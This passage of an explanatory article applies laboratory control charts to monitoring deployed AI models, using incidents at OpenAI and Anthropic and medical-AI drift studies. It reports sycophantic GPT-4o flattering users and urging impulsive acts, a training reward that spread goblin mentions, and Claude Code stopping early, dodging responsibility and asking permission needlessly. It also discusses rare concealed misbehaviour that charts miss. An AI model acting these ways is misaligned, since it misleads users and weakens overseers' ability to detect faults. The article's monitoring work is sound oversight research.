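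Such comparisons go back at least to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported large changes between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Critics objected that some of the changes were in format. The three researchers also measured how often a single version's answers disagreed with each other, and Kaplan reports the rates as 2.8% and 7.0%.

### Which check to use when

An operator who runs both checks can use one to interpret the other. The explanations in the table are inferences from how the two checks work.

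| Fixed prompts | Live outputs | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The model has changed, or the judge has |
| Changed | Steady | The change affects requests that users rarely send, or the model now treats tests differently |
| Steady | Changed | The users have changed, or the model has changed on requests that the set doesn't cover |
| Steady | Steady | Nothing has changed, or the change is too small or too rare for either check |

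Live averages can reveal a problem with an update only after users have received its outputs. In the earlier comparison of block sizes, a chart with blocks of 2,000 needed about 8,000 live outputs on average to detect a rise in refusals from 4% to 5%. Running 10,000 recorded requests through the old and new versions before release would show a rise of that size clearly, because chance differences between the two refusal rates would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.3 percentage points.

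Fixed tests can't cover everything users will ask, particularly after an update that adds new abilities. An operator should therefore run them before a release, then send the new version to a small share of users and chart its live outputs from the first day. If the chart raises an alarm, re-running the fixed prompts is a quick early step in the alarm work-up, the set procedure for finding the cause. If the results haven't changed, the operator should next examine the live requests behind the alarm and add any kind missing from the test set to its next version.

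## What hospital laboratories found in routine use

Some laboratories have run moving averages of patients' results in daily work and looked for the cause of each alarm. The table shows three such trials.

| Trial | Tests | Length | Averages | Alarms | Alarm rate | Alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Rossum's first trial | 24 | 100 days | 303,871 | 76 | 0.025% | 5.3 |
| Netherlands Cancer Institute | 16 | 10 months | About 670,000 | 202 | 0.030% | 4.7 |
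| Outpatient laboratory, Belgrade | 10 | 6 months | 73,059 | 17 | 0.023% | 0.7 |

### What set off the alarms

In the first trial, staff investigated 41 of the 54 alarms that came during office hours. They found one failed electrode unit and one bad calibration, which the control measurements had missed because of unsuitable settings. In ten cases, the analyzer differed significantly from a second one, which the team recorded as possible bias. Two alarms came from samples that weren't human, two from single patients with extreme results, and one from a mistake made before the test. Staff found no cause for 20 alarms and reached no conclusion on the other four.

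So only two of the 41 were clear analyzer faults. The ten possible biases are harder to judge, because two analyzers can differ for months and comparing them doesn't show which one changed.

Technicians at the Netherlands Cancer Institute investigated alarms around the clock. Van Rossum reports in *What steps are necessary to implement patient moving average for real-time QC* that 26% of the alarms with a complete, documented investigation reflected errors beyond the allowable bias, 13.7% reflected errors beyond the total allowable error, and 9.2% led to an immediate technical correction. Two alarms exposed major problems, which led the laboratory to correct patients' results or take a blood-cell analyzer out of service.

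The institute had picked tests that are hard to monitor with control material, such as those with a history of sudden errors or no stable material. The same charts might find fewer errors on a laboratory's other tests. But many of the institute's patients are very ill, which makes its averages noisier than in most hospitals.

In *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control*, Lukić and Ignjatović (2021) sort every alarm at the Belgrade laboratory by cause. Nine came from unusual patients, including two pregnant women in a row with low albumin. Two came from bad samples, one of them diluted with saline. Four had no known cause. They attributed the last two, both for sodium, to small shifts in the analyzer, although control measurements passed both times. After recalibrating, staff repeated that day's sodium tests, and no result changed by more than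 the allowable 4 mmol/L.

Even those two shifts may have been due to chance. For each of nine alarms, staff re-measured three samples from the previous working day and recorded a shift if any of them differed from its first result by more than 2 SD of the analyzer's own variation. Two of the nine checks found a shift. The first and second measurements both vary, so if their errors are independent, a sound analyzer would fail this check about 40% of the time.

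Lukić and Ignjatović don't regard the alarms caused by patients as false, because the chart had correctly detected something unusual. That is reasonable in a laboratory with less than one alarm a week. An AI operator with 200 charts would probably regard an alarm set off by one eccentric customer as false.

### Faults without an alarm

None of the trials measured how many faults the charts missed. Staff investigated alarms, but nobody systematically re-measured samples from periods without alarms to check the results. If the 26% held for all 202 alarms at the cancer institute, about 50 of them reflected errors beyond the allowable bias. The total number of such errors in those ten months is unknown, and could have been 60 or 600. Simulations with inserted errors can estimate what share the charts miss, but only for the kinds of error that researchers think to insert.

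The low alarm rates are also weaker evidence than they seem. Van Rossum's method sets the control limits so that past data produce a manageable number of alarms, and the Belgrade team used the highest and lowest averages on record, so a rate near 0.03% mostly reflects how the limits were chosen.

No trial compared laboratories that used the charts with laboratories that didn't. Mark Cervinski, who runs the charts at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center, told Paxton (2020) that he knows they have caught errors that would otherwise have lasted many hours. But he had not formally collected data and said there was no objective measure yet.

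Van Rossum, who has a financial interest in the method, led two of the three trials. The Belgrade team chose its settings with MA Generator, the program his company sells.

An AI operator could measure missed faults more directly than these laboratories did. It could have people label a random sample of outputs from weeks without an alarm. Engineers could also put a known fault into a copy of the system, run recorded requests through it and feed the outputs to the charts without telling the staff who watch the charts.

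### Westgard's objections and the replies

In November 2020, the month the ten-month trial appeared in print, Westgard explained why he doubted that patient-based control was ready. He noted how often the field had rediscovered the idea, and argued that setting up the charts is at least ten times as complicated as planning control measurements, a task most laboratories already did badly.

He also objected to calling the chart "real-time", because it can't show anything until a block of patient samples has gone through the analyzer. Both sides agree that staff still need control material to start an analyzer and to investigate alarms.

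Van Rossum and colleagues addressed several of these points in 2021, though not in direct reply to Westgard. They argue that simulation now lets each laboratory choose and test its own settings, and that two prospective studies have shown that the method is practical and useful.

Leiden University Medical Center's experience supports Westgard's view that moving average quality control is difficult to set up. In *Moving average quality control of routine chemistry and hematology parameters* (2022), Van Andel, Henricks and colleagues, including Van Rossum, report using MA Generator and a full year of data to choose settings for nine tests. They dropped three tests because of noisy results or software problems. They ran charts of the other six for another year without acting on alarms, and changed the settings of all six. The calcium chart initially raised 22 alarms a month per analyzer, but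 only 0.7 after the team widened its limits and excluded four departments, including intensive care. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, which may explain some of the difficulty.

In Leiden, a chart detected a problem sooner than scheduled control measurements would have. During the pandemic the laboratory ran fewer tests for free thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, so each pack of reagent stayed in use for longer and the results began to drift. The chart raised an alarm about six hours before the next scheduled control. Staff ran a control at once, and it was out of range. Van Andel and colleagues estimate that the early alarm may have prevented up to 80 wrong results. Calling the method "real-time" is still an exaggeration, because an analyzer has to produce some faulty results before their average can move, as van Rossum (2018) more or less admits in *Moving average quality control*.

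The laboratories in Leiden and Belgrade both began with charts that couldn't disrupt routine work. In Belgrade, only one biochemist could see them. An AI operator would be wise to start the same way, because if a chart raises 22 alarms in its first month, staff may ignore it from then on.

### Adoption

LabCorp, a large American chain of laboratories, offers the strongest case for the method. Alex Katayev, its director of quality control, told Paxton that the company releases no result until the whole block, typically 50 patients, has passed. He said that it had cut its use of liquid control material by 75 to 80% and repeat testing by about half, saving millions of dollars a year. A hospital can't always hold results back for that long, and a chat assistant's users expect an answer within seconds. An AI operator could hold back outputs from overnight jobs, such as summarizing a batch of documents.

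Other laboratories have given up. Lurie Children's Hospital of Chicago tried charts of sodium and potassium, but switched them off after a Windows upgrade proved incompatible with the software. It later built a dashboard of patients' averages, which had no alarms at the time.

The latest adoption figures come from Sten Westgard (2025), *2025 Great Global QC Survey Results*, which reports over 1,280 responses from laboratories around the world. The share that did not use patients' data for quality control rose from 62% in 2021 to 67.6% in 2025, and the share that used it for a significant part of their tests fell from about 14.5% to 8.5%. This apparent fall in use may not be real, because the two surveys drew different mixes of laboratories, with more American ones in 2025. A maker of control material supported the 2025 survey.

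The follow-up *2025 Great Global Survey* (Westgard, 2025) examines what the method achieved for its users. Of the 877 laboratories that didn't use patients' data, 76.7% repeated a control measurement after it failed, compared with 73.4% of the 109 that used such data on more than a tenth of their tests. With a group this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. Westgard concludes that patient-based control makes little difference, but repeating a failed control has little to do with whether a moving average catches faults that controls miss.

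Official guidance still puts control material first. In *2025 IFCC Recommendations for IQC*, James Westgard (2025) praises the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry's new recommendations for keeping to the fundamentals while others want to abolish traditional controls. The recommendations present patient-based control as an alternative where control material isn't available. Since 2022, ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, has also stated that quality control should be able to detect differences between reagent batches, the kind of fault that controls missed in Nanjing, but it leaves the choice of method to the laboratory.

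### Working up an alarm

Van Rossum describes the cancer institute's three-step work-up in an interview in *Ten-Month Evaluation of the Routine Application of Patient Moving Average*. Technicians first measure control material, because it quickly shows whether there is a large error. Then they re-measure four recent patients' samples and compare the results with those from the second analyzer. They choose samples with high results if the average crossed its upper limit, and samples with low results if it crossed its lower limit. This second step can reveal smaller errors than the control material does. Finally, they review recent results for a single extreme patient or a spoiled sample.

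The Belgrade laboratory reverses the order and reviews patients' results first. That review was enough to explain most of its alarms. The laboratory has only one chemistry analyzer, so it re-measures old samples on the same machine.

The same steps could work for a deployed model. This is inference, since the hospital trials tested them only on analyzers.

| Laboratory | Deployed model | What it can show |
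|---|---|---|
| No counterpart | Re-score stored outputs with the judge model | Whether the judge has changed |
| Measure control material | Run the fixed test prompts | Whether the model has changed on the kinds of request they cover |
| Re-measure patients' samples on a second analyzer | Send the same recent requests to the current and previous versions | Whether the new version behaves differently on current traffic |
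| Review recent patients | Read recent requests and outputs | Whether one customer, one topic or a broken input explains the alarm |

To compare an old model version with a new one, the operator needs thousands of requests, as in the earlier comparisons. Four are too few because a model's answers vary, whereas a blood sample gives nearly the same reading each time. If a model refuses 4% of requests, there is an 85% chance that four random requests produce no refusals.

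Choosing the extreme cases, as the technicians do, would also mislead the operator. Suppose the operator sends the previous version only requests that the assistant has just refused. In the running example, the assistant refuses 42% of security requests and 2% of ordinary ones. If every request within a group has the same chance of refusal, even an identical model would refuse only 23% of the refused requests the second time. The operator would wrongly conclude that the new version was much stricter. The operator can avoid this by running a random sample of recent requests through both versions again.

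Reading the outputs behind an alarm is partly a way to find faulty inputs, the equivalent of a saline-diluted sample. For example, a customer's software might start cutting documents off after the first page, so that the model keeps replying that it can't answer. The refusal rate would rise even though the model was behaving correctly. Leiden's software helps by listing the results behind an alarm with their time, department and analyzer, which makes it easy to tell one extreme patient from a general drift. For a model, the list would need the customer, topic, model version and group of servers.

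### The fault that had vanished

Van Rossum's 2018 review describes a sodium alarm after which staff first measured the controls and found nothing wrong, because the analyzer was already working properly again. They discovered that it had failed temporarily, by enough to matter clinically, only when they re-measured the patients' samples. Cervinski told Paxton that errors can last 10, 30 or 40 minutes and then resolve themselves, and that measuring control material would never detect them.

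Staff who checked only the controls would dismiss such an alarm. At Leiden, staff hold back a test's results after an alarm but resume reporting once the controls pass, and look for the cause later that day. They re-measure patients' samples only if the controls fail. Van Rossum's *Consider moving average quality control when internal control is insufficient or inefficient* recommends re-running recent samples as well as the controls.

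The sodium fault was discovered because the laboratory still had the blood. An AI operator needs to keep requests and outputs for the same reason. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, and a faulty filter doubles refusals from 4% to 8% for half an hour. The assistant then refuses about 1,670 of some 20,800 requests, instead of 830. Fixed prompts run an hour later produce normal results. If the operator reruns the stored requests and gets about 830 refusals, the fault was in the system. If there are about 1,670 again, users were probably asking for different things. Without the stored requests, it would be hard to tell which explanation was right.

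The record should include the input the model actually received, the results its tools returned, the settings, the versions of the weights and system prompt, the servers, and the time. At Lurie Children's, the server was too small to keep past data, so staff had to save screenshots of the graphs.

In Belgrade, all ten substances stay stable in a refrigerated sample for more than 72 hours, which covers the longest gap between two working days. An AI operator has to keep conversations through the chart's delay as well as any such gap, but privacy rules may limit how long it can keep them. The earlier chart with blocks of 2,000 took about four days to detect a small rise in refusals, so deleting all conversations after three days would often destroy the first evidence before the alarm.

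## How changes in deployed AI models were found

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several unwanted changes in their deployed models. Users' complaints helped expose all of them, and neither company describes using a control chart. Any claim about what a chart would have shown is therefore an inference. It also benefits from hindsight, because an operator must decide what to chart before anything goes wrong.

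### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

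The company watched early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, so staff changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted roughly five days.

Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But its evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test comparing the old and new versions on live users, people seemed to like the new one. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the positive results and later called that the wrong decision.

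A judge model that labeled flattering answers would probably have exposed the problem during the A/B test, before most users had the update. If the share of flattering answers had risen from 10% to 15%, for example, about 900 conversations with each version would have been enough to detect the rise in 90% of such tests. OpenAI already had a suitable comparison but lacked the right measure. A chart of thumbs-up ratings might even have shown an improvement. A control chart with an upper limit as well as a lower one could still have helped by prompting staff to ask why.

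### Faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates two of the faults. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and got worse from August 29. The other affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. Anthropic said that detailed user reports helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

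The longer of these two faults lasted 30 days. According to moatmoat's summary, *Anthropic Postmortem*, early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. The programmer Simon Willison, quoting the company's report, noted that its evaluations did not capture the decline users described and that its privacy rules slowed the search for the cause (Willison, in *Anthropic*).

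*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary, reports that the misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. The rate reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The fault affected about 30% of Claude Code users. Even a low rate can affect many users, because each sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of being affected at least once.

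A chart of overall quality would probably have caught this fault at the end of August but not at the beginning. Suppose a judge marks 4% of normal answers as poor and 20% of answers to misrouted requests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises only to 4.13%, and an ordinary change in traffic could raise it as much. With 16% misrouted, it rises to about 6.6%, which a chart with blocks of 2,000 answers would almost always detect at the first check.

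Charting each type of server separately would have revealed the fault sooner. If the wrong servers handled few requests besides the misrouted ones, their first 200 answers would have included about 40 poor ones, twice the number that raises an alarm in the earlier block-size table. At the initial misrouting rate, those 200 answers would have arrived within 25,000 requests. Counting the requests each type of server handled might have revealed the fault even sooner, without a judge.

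Odd characters are also easy to count. If characters from the wrong alphabet normally appear in one answer in 100,000 and a fault raises that to one in 1,000, a block of 10,000 answers will contain about ten cases, where there would usually be none. The fault that selected worse responses left no such marker, so to find it an operator would need judge scores for each type of server, or the same test prompts run many times on each.

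### The goblins

Changes in training can spread a habit so gradually that nobody knows when it began. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favor outputs that mentioned a creature over outputs for the same problem that did not.

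People noticed GPT-5.1's habit of mentioning goblins before OpenAI measured it. After the model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them. The team found that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, but the level did not seem especially alarming.

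OpenAI connected the goblin mentions to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed a bigger increase in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. If they had mentioned goblins no more often than the rest, the overall rate would have been about a third as high.

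OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after it first measured the increase. By then, mentions of goblins had spread beyond that personality. During training, they had grown by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI had trained later models on some of the models' outputs. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees tried it in Codex, the company's coding tool, they noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

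A chart of word frequencies would probably have shown the rise in "goblin" within days of the GPT-5.1 launch, even if the operator was not looking for that word. Suppose the operator charts 50,000 words, each of which normally appears once in 10,000 responses, and accepts one false alarm a week across all of them. With 100,000 responses a day, a word would normally appear about ten times a day and would have to appear 28 times to raise an alarm. A 175% rise would bring the average to 27.5, so the word would raise an alarm on roughly half of all days. With a million responses a day, it would raise an alarm every day.

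These figures account only for random variation. How often words appear also depends on users' interests, and "goblin" presumably becomes more common around Halloween, which fell shortly before GPT-5.1 was released. Comparing the old and new versions in the same week would remove that effect.

But OpenAI already had the 175% figure in November, so detection was not the main obstacle. The company decided that the change was harmless, which was reasonable judging by its size alone. Breaking the figure down by personality might have led the company to the faulty reward months earlier. With the two-stage alarms described above, a sharp relative rise could prompt a search for the cause even when the level is too low to justify changing the model.

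The breakdown would also have helped after the repair, when someone watching only the overall rate could have thought the problem was solved. Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell in March, when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, because this removed the most affected responses from the traffic. GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, then mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

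### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the models. The last column of the table is analysis.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Where it applied | Chart that would probably have shown it |
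|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sessions on the default setting | Length of reasoning, files read before each edit |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions resumed after an hour or more | Cache misses in resumed sessions |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sessions with the new system prompt | Judged coding success, charted by model version |

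Anthropic began investigating in early March. The changes affected different slices of traffic at different times, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The company found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems. It fixed the last of them on April 20. Fortune (2026) reports that by then several users had said they were canceling their subscriptions.

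Anthropic had lowered the effort setting on purpose, because long reasoning sometimes made the tool appear frozen. In its tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster for most tasks. A chart of reasoning length would have shown a drop on March 4, but the company already knew about the change. It had overestimated how much quality users would give up for speed, and it learned this from their complaints.

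The deletion bug was in software that was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to an old session, to save money. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested versions meant for the public. Finding the cause took more than a week.

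This fault left a trace that can be measured without a judge. The service normally caches the text it has already processed so that the next request takes less computation. Deleting reasoning changed that text, so the cached copy no longer matched and the service had to process more of it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of cache misses in resumed sessions would probably have shown a jump soon after March 26.

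These sessions can make up much of a heavy user's work, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026) reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 sessions open on his computer, and he estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

The last change was a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. The company later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

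Anthropic released the instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a chart of all sessions would have mixed the effects of the new model and the new instruction. Opus 4.6 received only the instruction, so a chart of its sessions alone could have isolated the instruction's effect. If a judge had found that 70% of those sessions succeeded before the change and 67% afterwards, the drop would have been more than 6 SD in a block of 10,000 independent sessions but only about 2 SD in a block of 1,000. Even then, the people who stayed with Opus 4.6 after Opus 4.7 appeared may have had different work from those who switched.

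### A customer who counted

One customer, Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chipmaker AMD, measured Claude Code's live behavior across 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Claw Times, citing figures from The Register, reports that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that detected Claude stopping too early, avoiding responsibility or asking for permission needlessly recorded no violations before March 8, then averaged ten a day until the end of the month.

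These counts come from live work, and their dates help narrow down the cause. The deletion bug began on March 26, so it can't have caused a change on March 8, but the lower effort setting took effect on March 4 and could have. However, the counts come from one customer's projects, and a change in that customer's work could also have affected them.

Part of the analysis used the model's visible reasoning, a less reliable measure. bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, replied that a setting introduced in February hid the reasoning from the screen without reducing it. Visible reasoning could therefore have fallen even if the model's behavior had not changed. An operator can likewise mistake a change in its own logging software for a change in the model.

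Outsiders can count only what is visible to them in the product. According to InfoQ (2026), users complained that Claude Code handed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. Anthropic could easily track the share of tasks handed to Haiku.

Most of the safeguards Anthropic announced afterwards apply before or during a release. The company promised that more of its staff would use the public version and that every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could reduce intelligence. A gradual rollout would let Anthropic compare the old and new versions on the same traffic.

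### Earlier experiments on medical AI

Researchers have tested control charts on AI systems mainly in medicine, and mostly before 2025. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, argued that hospitals should set up units to monitor their algorithms with the methods they already use for quality control. Their example is a hypothetical system that predicts dangerous drops in blood pressure. Its predictions will always contain some error, which is acceptable if it is within the manufacturer's specification, for example within 5 mmHg 95% of the time. A control chart should raise an alarm when something else changes, such as the hospital's guidelines for treating low blood pressure.

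Feng and colleagues also explain why the transfer from industry is difficult. Factory data are more uniform than hospital data, and a hospital may wait a long time to learn whether a prediction was right. Treatment can also hide whether it was right. If doctors act on a warning and the patient's blood pressure never drops, the warning looks false even if it was correct.

Two studies by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration and academic partners then tried CUSUM charts. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) charted a mammography model's specificity, the share of cancer-free exams it correctly cleared. In the simulation, the model read 100 exams a day for 60 days. For the next 60 days, the researchers passed the images through a noise filter, and specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%,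 a shift of about 1.6 SD. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different settings for the alarm limit h and the allowance k.

| h | k | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 4 | 1 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 5 | 1 | 8.9 days | No false alarms |

With k = 0.5, false alarms were about half as frequent as theory predicts for independent, normally distributed readings. That may be partly because every run began with both totals at zero and had only 60 days to raise a false alarm. The figure of 14,979 days is very uncertain because it is based on only four false alarms in 1,000 runs.

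A badly chosen allowance, k, can make the chart much slower to detect a shift. In a separate simulation with artificial data, the average fell by 0.6 SD. With h = 4, the CUSUM took 27 days to detect the fall when k was 0.6 and 184 days when k was 1. The usual advice is to set k to half the shift, which here is 0.3.

The mammography result also shows why an alarm needs interpreting. Higher specificity is normally welcome, but a filter that makes the model flag fewer healthy women might also make it miss cancers. The test used only cancer-free exams, so it couldn't show whether this happened. A working clinic also doesn't know on the day of the exam which patients are free of cancer.

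*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) avoided that delay by charting how closely each day's 100 images resembled the training images, instead of charting the model's accuracy. In a CT test, slices from the wrong angle made up at most 1% of images in the first month and 3% to 5% in the second. The CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. A chart with 3 SD limits raised an alarm on day 34, but most later days fell within its limits, so staff might have dismissed the alarm as a single bad day.

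In a second test, 2% to 4% of the images in a stream of chest X-rays were something else, such as CT scans or X-rays of bones. The CUSUM detected these on the first day, while the averages on the 3 SD chart moved toward the lower limit. The CUSUM also reacted within a day when children's X-rays entered a stream of adults', but it had already raised false alarms before the change. The study shows only one simulated series for each case, too few to establish a false alarm rate. For the CT test, the team had also trained the software on labeled examples of the wrong angles, which an operator facing an unknown fault wouldn't have.

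### A real change that accuracy didn't show

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real rather than simulated change, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model for detecting 14 conditions. The model's average AUROC, a measure of how well it separated patients with and without each condition, barely changed during the first wave. But a statistical test that compared recent images and model outputs with earlier ones detected the change after a delay.

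Each comparison used 500 images from periods of at least 30 days with a 30-day gap between them, so the design caused some delay in detecting changes. The team did not correct for repeated testing. At the 5% significance level they used, an unchanged hospital would produce a false alarm in about one comparison in 20.

When the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients, a test that used only the model's outputs was nearly as sensitive as one that also used the images. This is the most encouraging result for an AI operator, because the test needed no correct diagnoses. But sensitivity varied widely between patient groups. With 4,000 images in each sample, replacing 5% of them with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the test that used both images and outputs, while for patients over 65 it took 30%. By the hospital's age figures, these replacements would raise the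 share of patients aged 18 to 35 from 6% to about 11%, and the share of patients over 65 from 62% to about 73%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the differences between groups.

Detection also depended on sample size. When X-rays of men were added, samples of 4,000 revealed the change once 40% of the images had been replaced, but samples of 500 never came close. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, but a large chat service produces that many outputs in minutes.

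The flat AUROC doesn't prove that the model was unaffected, because software had extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a change in patients can also distort such labels. A positive drift test doesn't prove harm either. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, an October 2026 study of chest X-ray monitoring, examines what has changed, and what action is justified, when the measures disagree.

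### What operators of language models use now

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that few organizations can reliably assess the quality of a language model's live outputs beyond basic figures such as error rates and response times. A review of monitoring practice, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), lists many additional methods, including significance tests, fixed thresholds, judge models and separate checks on subgroups.

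According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), commercial tools have settled on two statistics. For continuous measures such as response length, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For categories, they use the Population Stability Index,

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) ln(p_i/q_i),

where p_i and q_i are again the reference and current shares of category i.

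Both can mislead an operator who uses standard settings. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable, but in the earlier example, where 4% of outputs moved to another category, the PSI is only 0.016. If the operator sorts outputs into refusals and everything else, refusals have to rise from 4% to about 12% before the PSI reaches 0.1.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the opposite problem on a busy service. With a million outputs in each sample, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. Setting limits by how large a shift is allowable would avoid both problems.

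*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes ProxyDrift, which monitors requests to an application with hundreds of millions of users for drift. It reduces the requests to structured descriptions and compares their distributions, so nobody has to read the text. This could help an operator recognize a change in the users, but the system does not yet cover the documents and other material that the model generates.

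Systems that are supposed to learn are harder to monitor. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found in simulations of interacting AI agents that fixed control limits raised false alarms during normal learning, while limits that adapted to recent behavior missed slow changes.

### How far the transfer has been tested

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies patient-based quality control or the Westgard rules to a language model's behavior, though one could exist under another name. The closest studies test other methods or other kinds of system.

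| Method | Closest test on an AI system | What caused the change |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Mammography model and radiology images | Inserted by researchers |
| Comparison of outputs with a reference period | Chest X-ray model | COVID-19, and inserted changes |
| Tests that allow constant checking | Li's monitor of judge scores, and the prediction-powered monitor by Zhang, Cai and colleagues | Real changes of judge, inserted faults, harder questions |
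| Fixed and adaptive control limits | Simulated groups of agents | Simulated |
| Westgard rules | None found | |
| Truncated moving averages, as laboratories use them | None found | |

Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest measuring how far a model's responses have moved from both the previous period and the original reference. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, by the statistician Yao Xie, proposes alarms on refusal rates and similar scores but reports no experiment.

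The statistics are the same for chatbot outputs as for blood samples. If refusals are independent and occur at a steady 4%, the false alarm rates calculated earlier are correct. But nobody has measured how often a real service departs from those assumptions, or how many alarms this would cause in ordinary weeks.

The companies could test control charts on faults they have already dated. Anthropic, for instance, knows that one fault reached Sonnet 4 on August 5, 2025, and grew worse on August 29. If it still has the outputs, or even daily counts from them, it could set control limits using data from June and July, then apply the charts to later data. Alarms before August 5 would give a first estimate of the false alarm rate, and the time from August 5 to the next alarm would give the detection delay. Dong and colleagues tested their laboratory charts against nine real events in much the same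 way. To keep hindsight from affecting the result, the people who choose the measures and limits should not know what the faults were.

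## Rare, constant and concealed misbehavior

The faults that OpenAI and Anthropic traced changed everyday outputs enough for users to notice, and a control chart is well suited to detecting such changes. It works poorly for misbehavior that is very rare, was already present when charting began, builds up slowly over many releases, or doesn't affect the charted measure.

### Too rare to chart

Suppose the operator has checked 10,000 of the assistant's outputs for malicious code and found none. If the true rate is p and outputs are independent, the chance of finding no case in n outputs is

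(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn),

which is 5% when pn is about 3. With 95% confidence, then, the rate is below about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 here. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a service with a million outputs a day, a rate just under that bound could still mean almost 300 cases a day.

The bound also assumes that the checker catches every case. If the judge catches only a fifth of them, like the one in *Catching One in Five*, the bound rises to 15/n.

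Detecting a change takes more outputs than setting a bound. Take a behavior that normally occurs once in 100,000 outputs and suddenly becomes twice as common. In n outputs, the usual number of cases is np, with an SD of about √(np), and the doubling adds another np. The extra cases reach a 3 SD limit when

np = 3√(np), so np = 9 and n = 900,000.

A block of that size would normally contain nine cases, or 18 after the doubling. Since 18 is at the limit, only about half of these blocks would raise an alarm.

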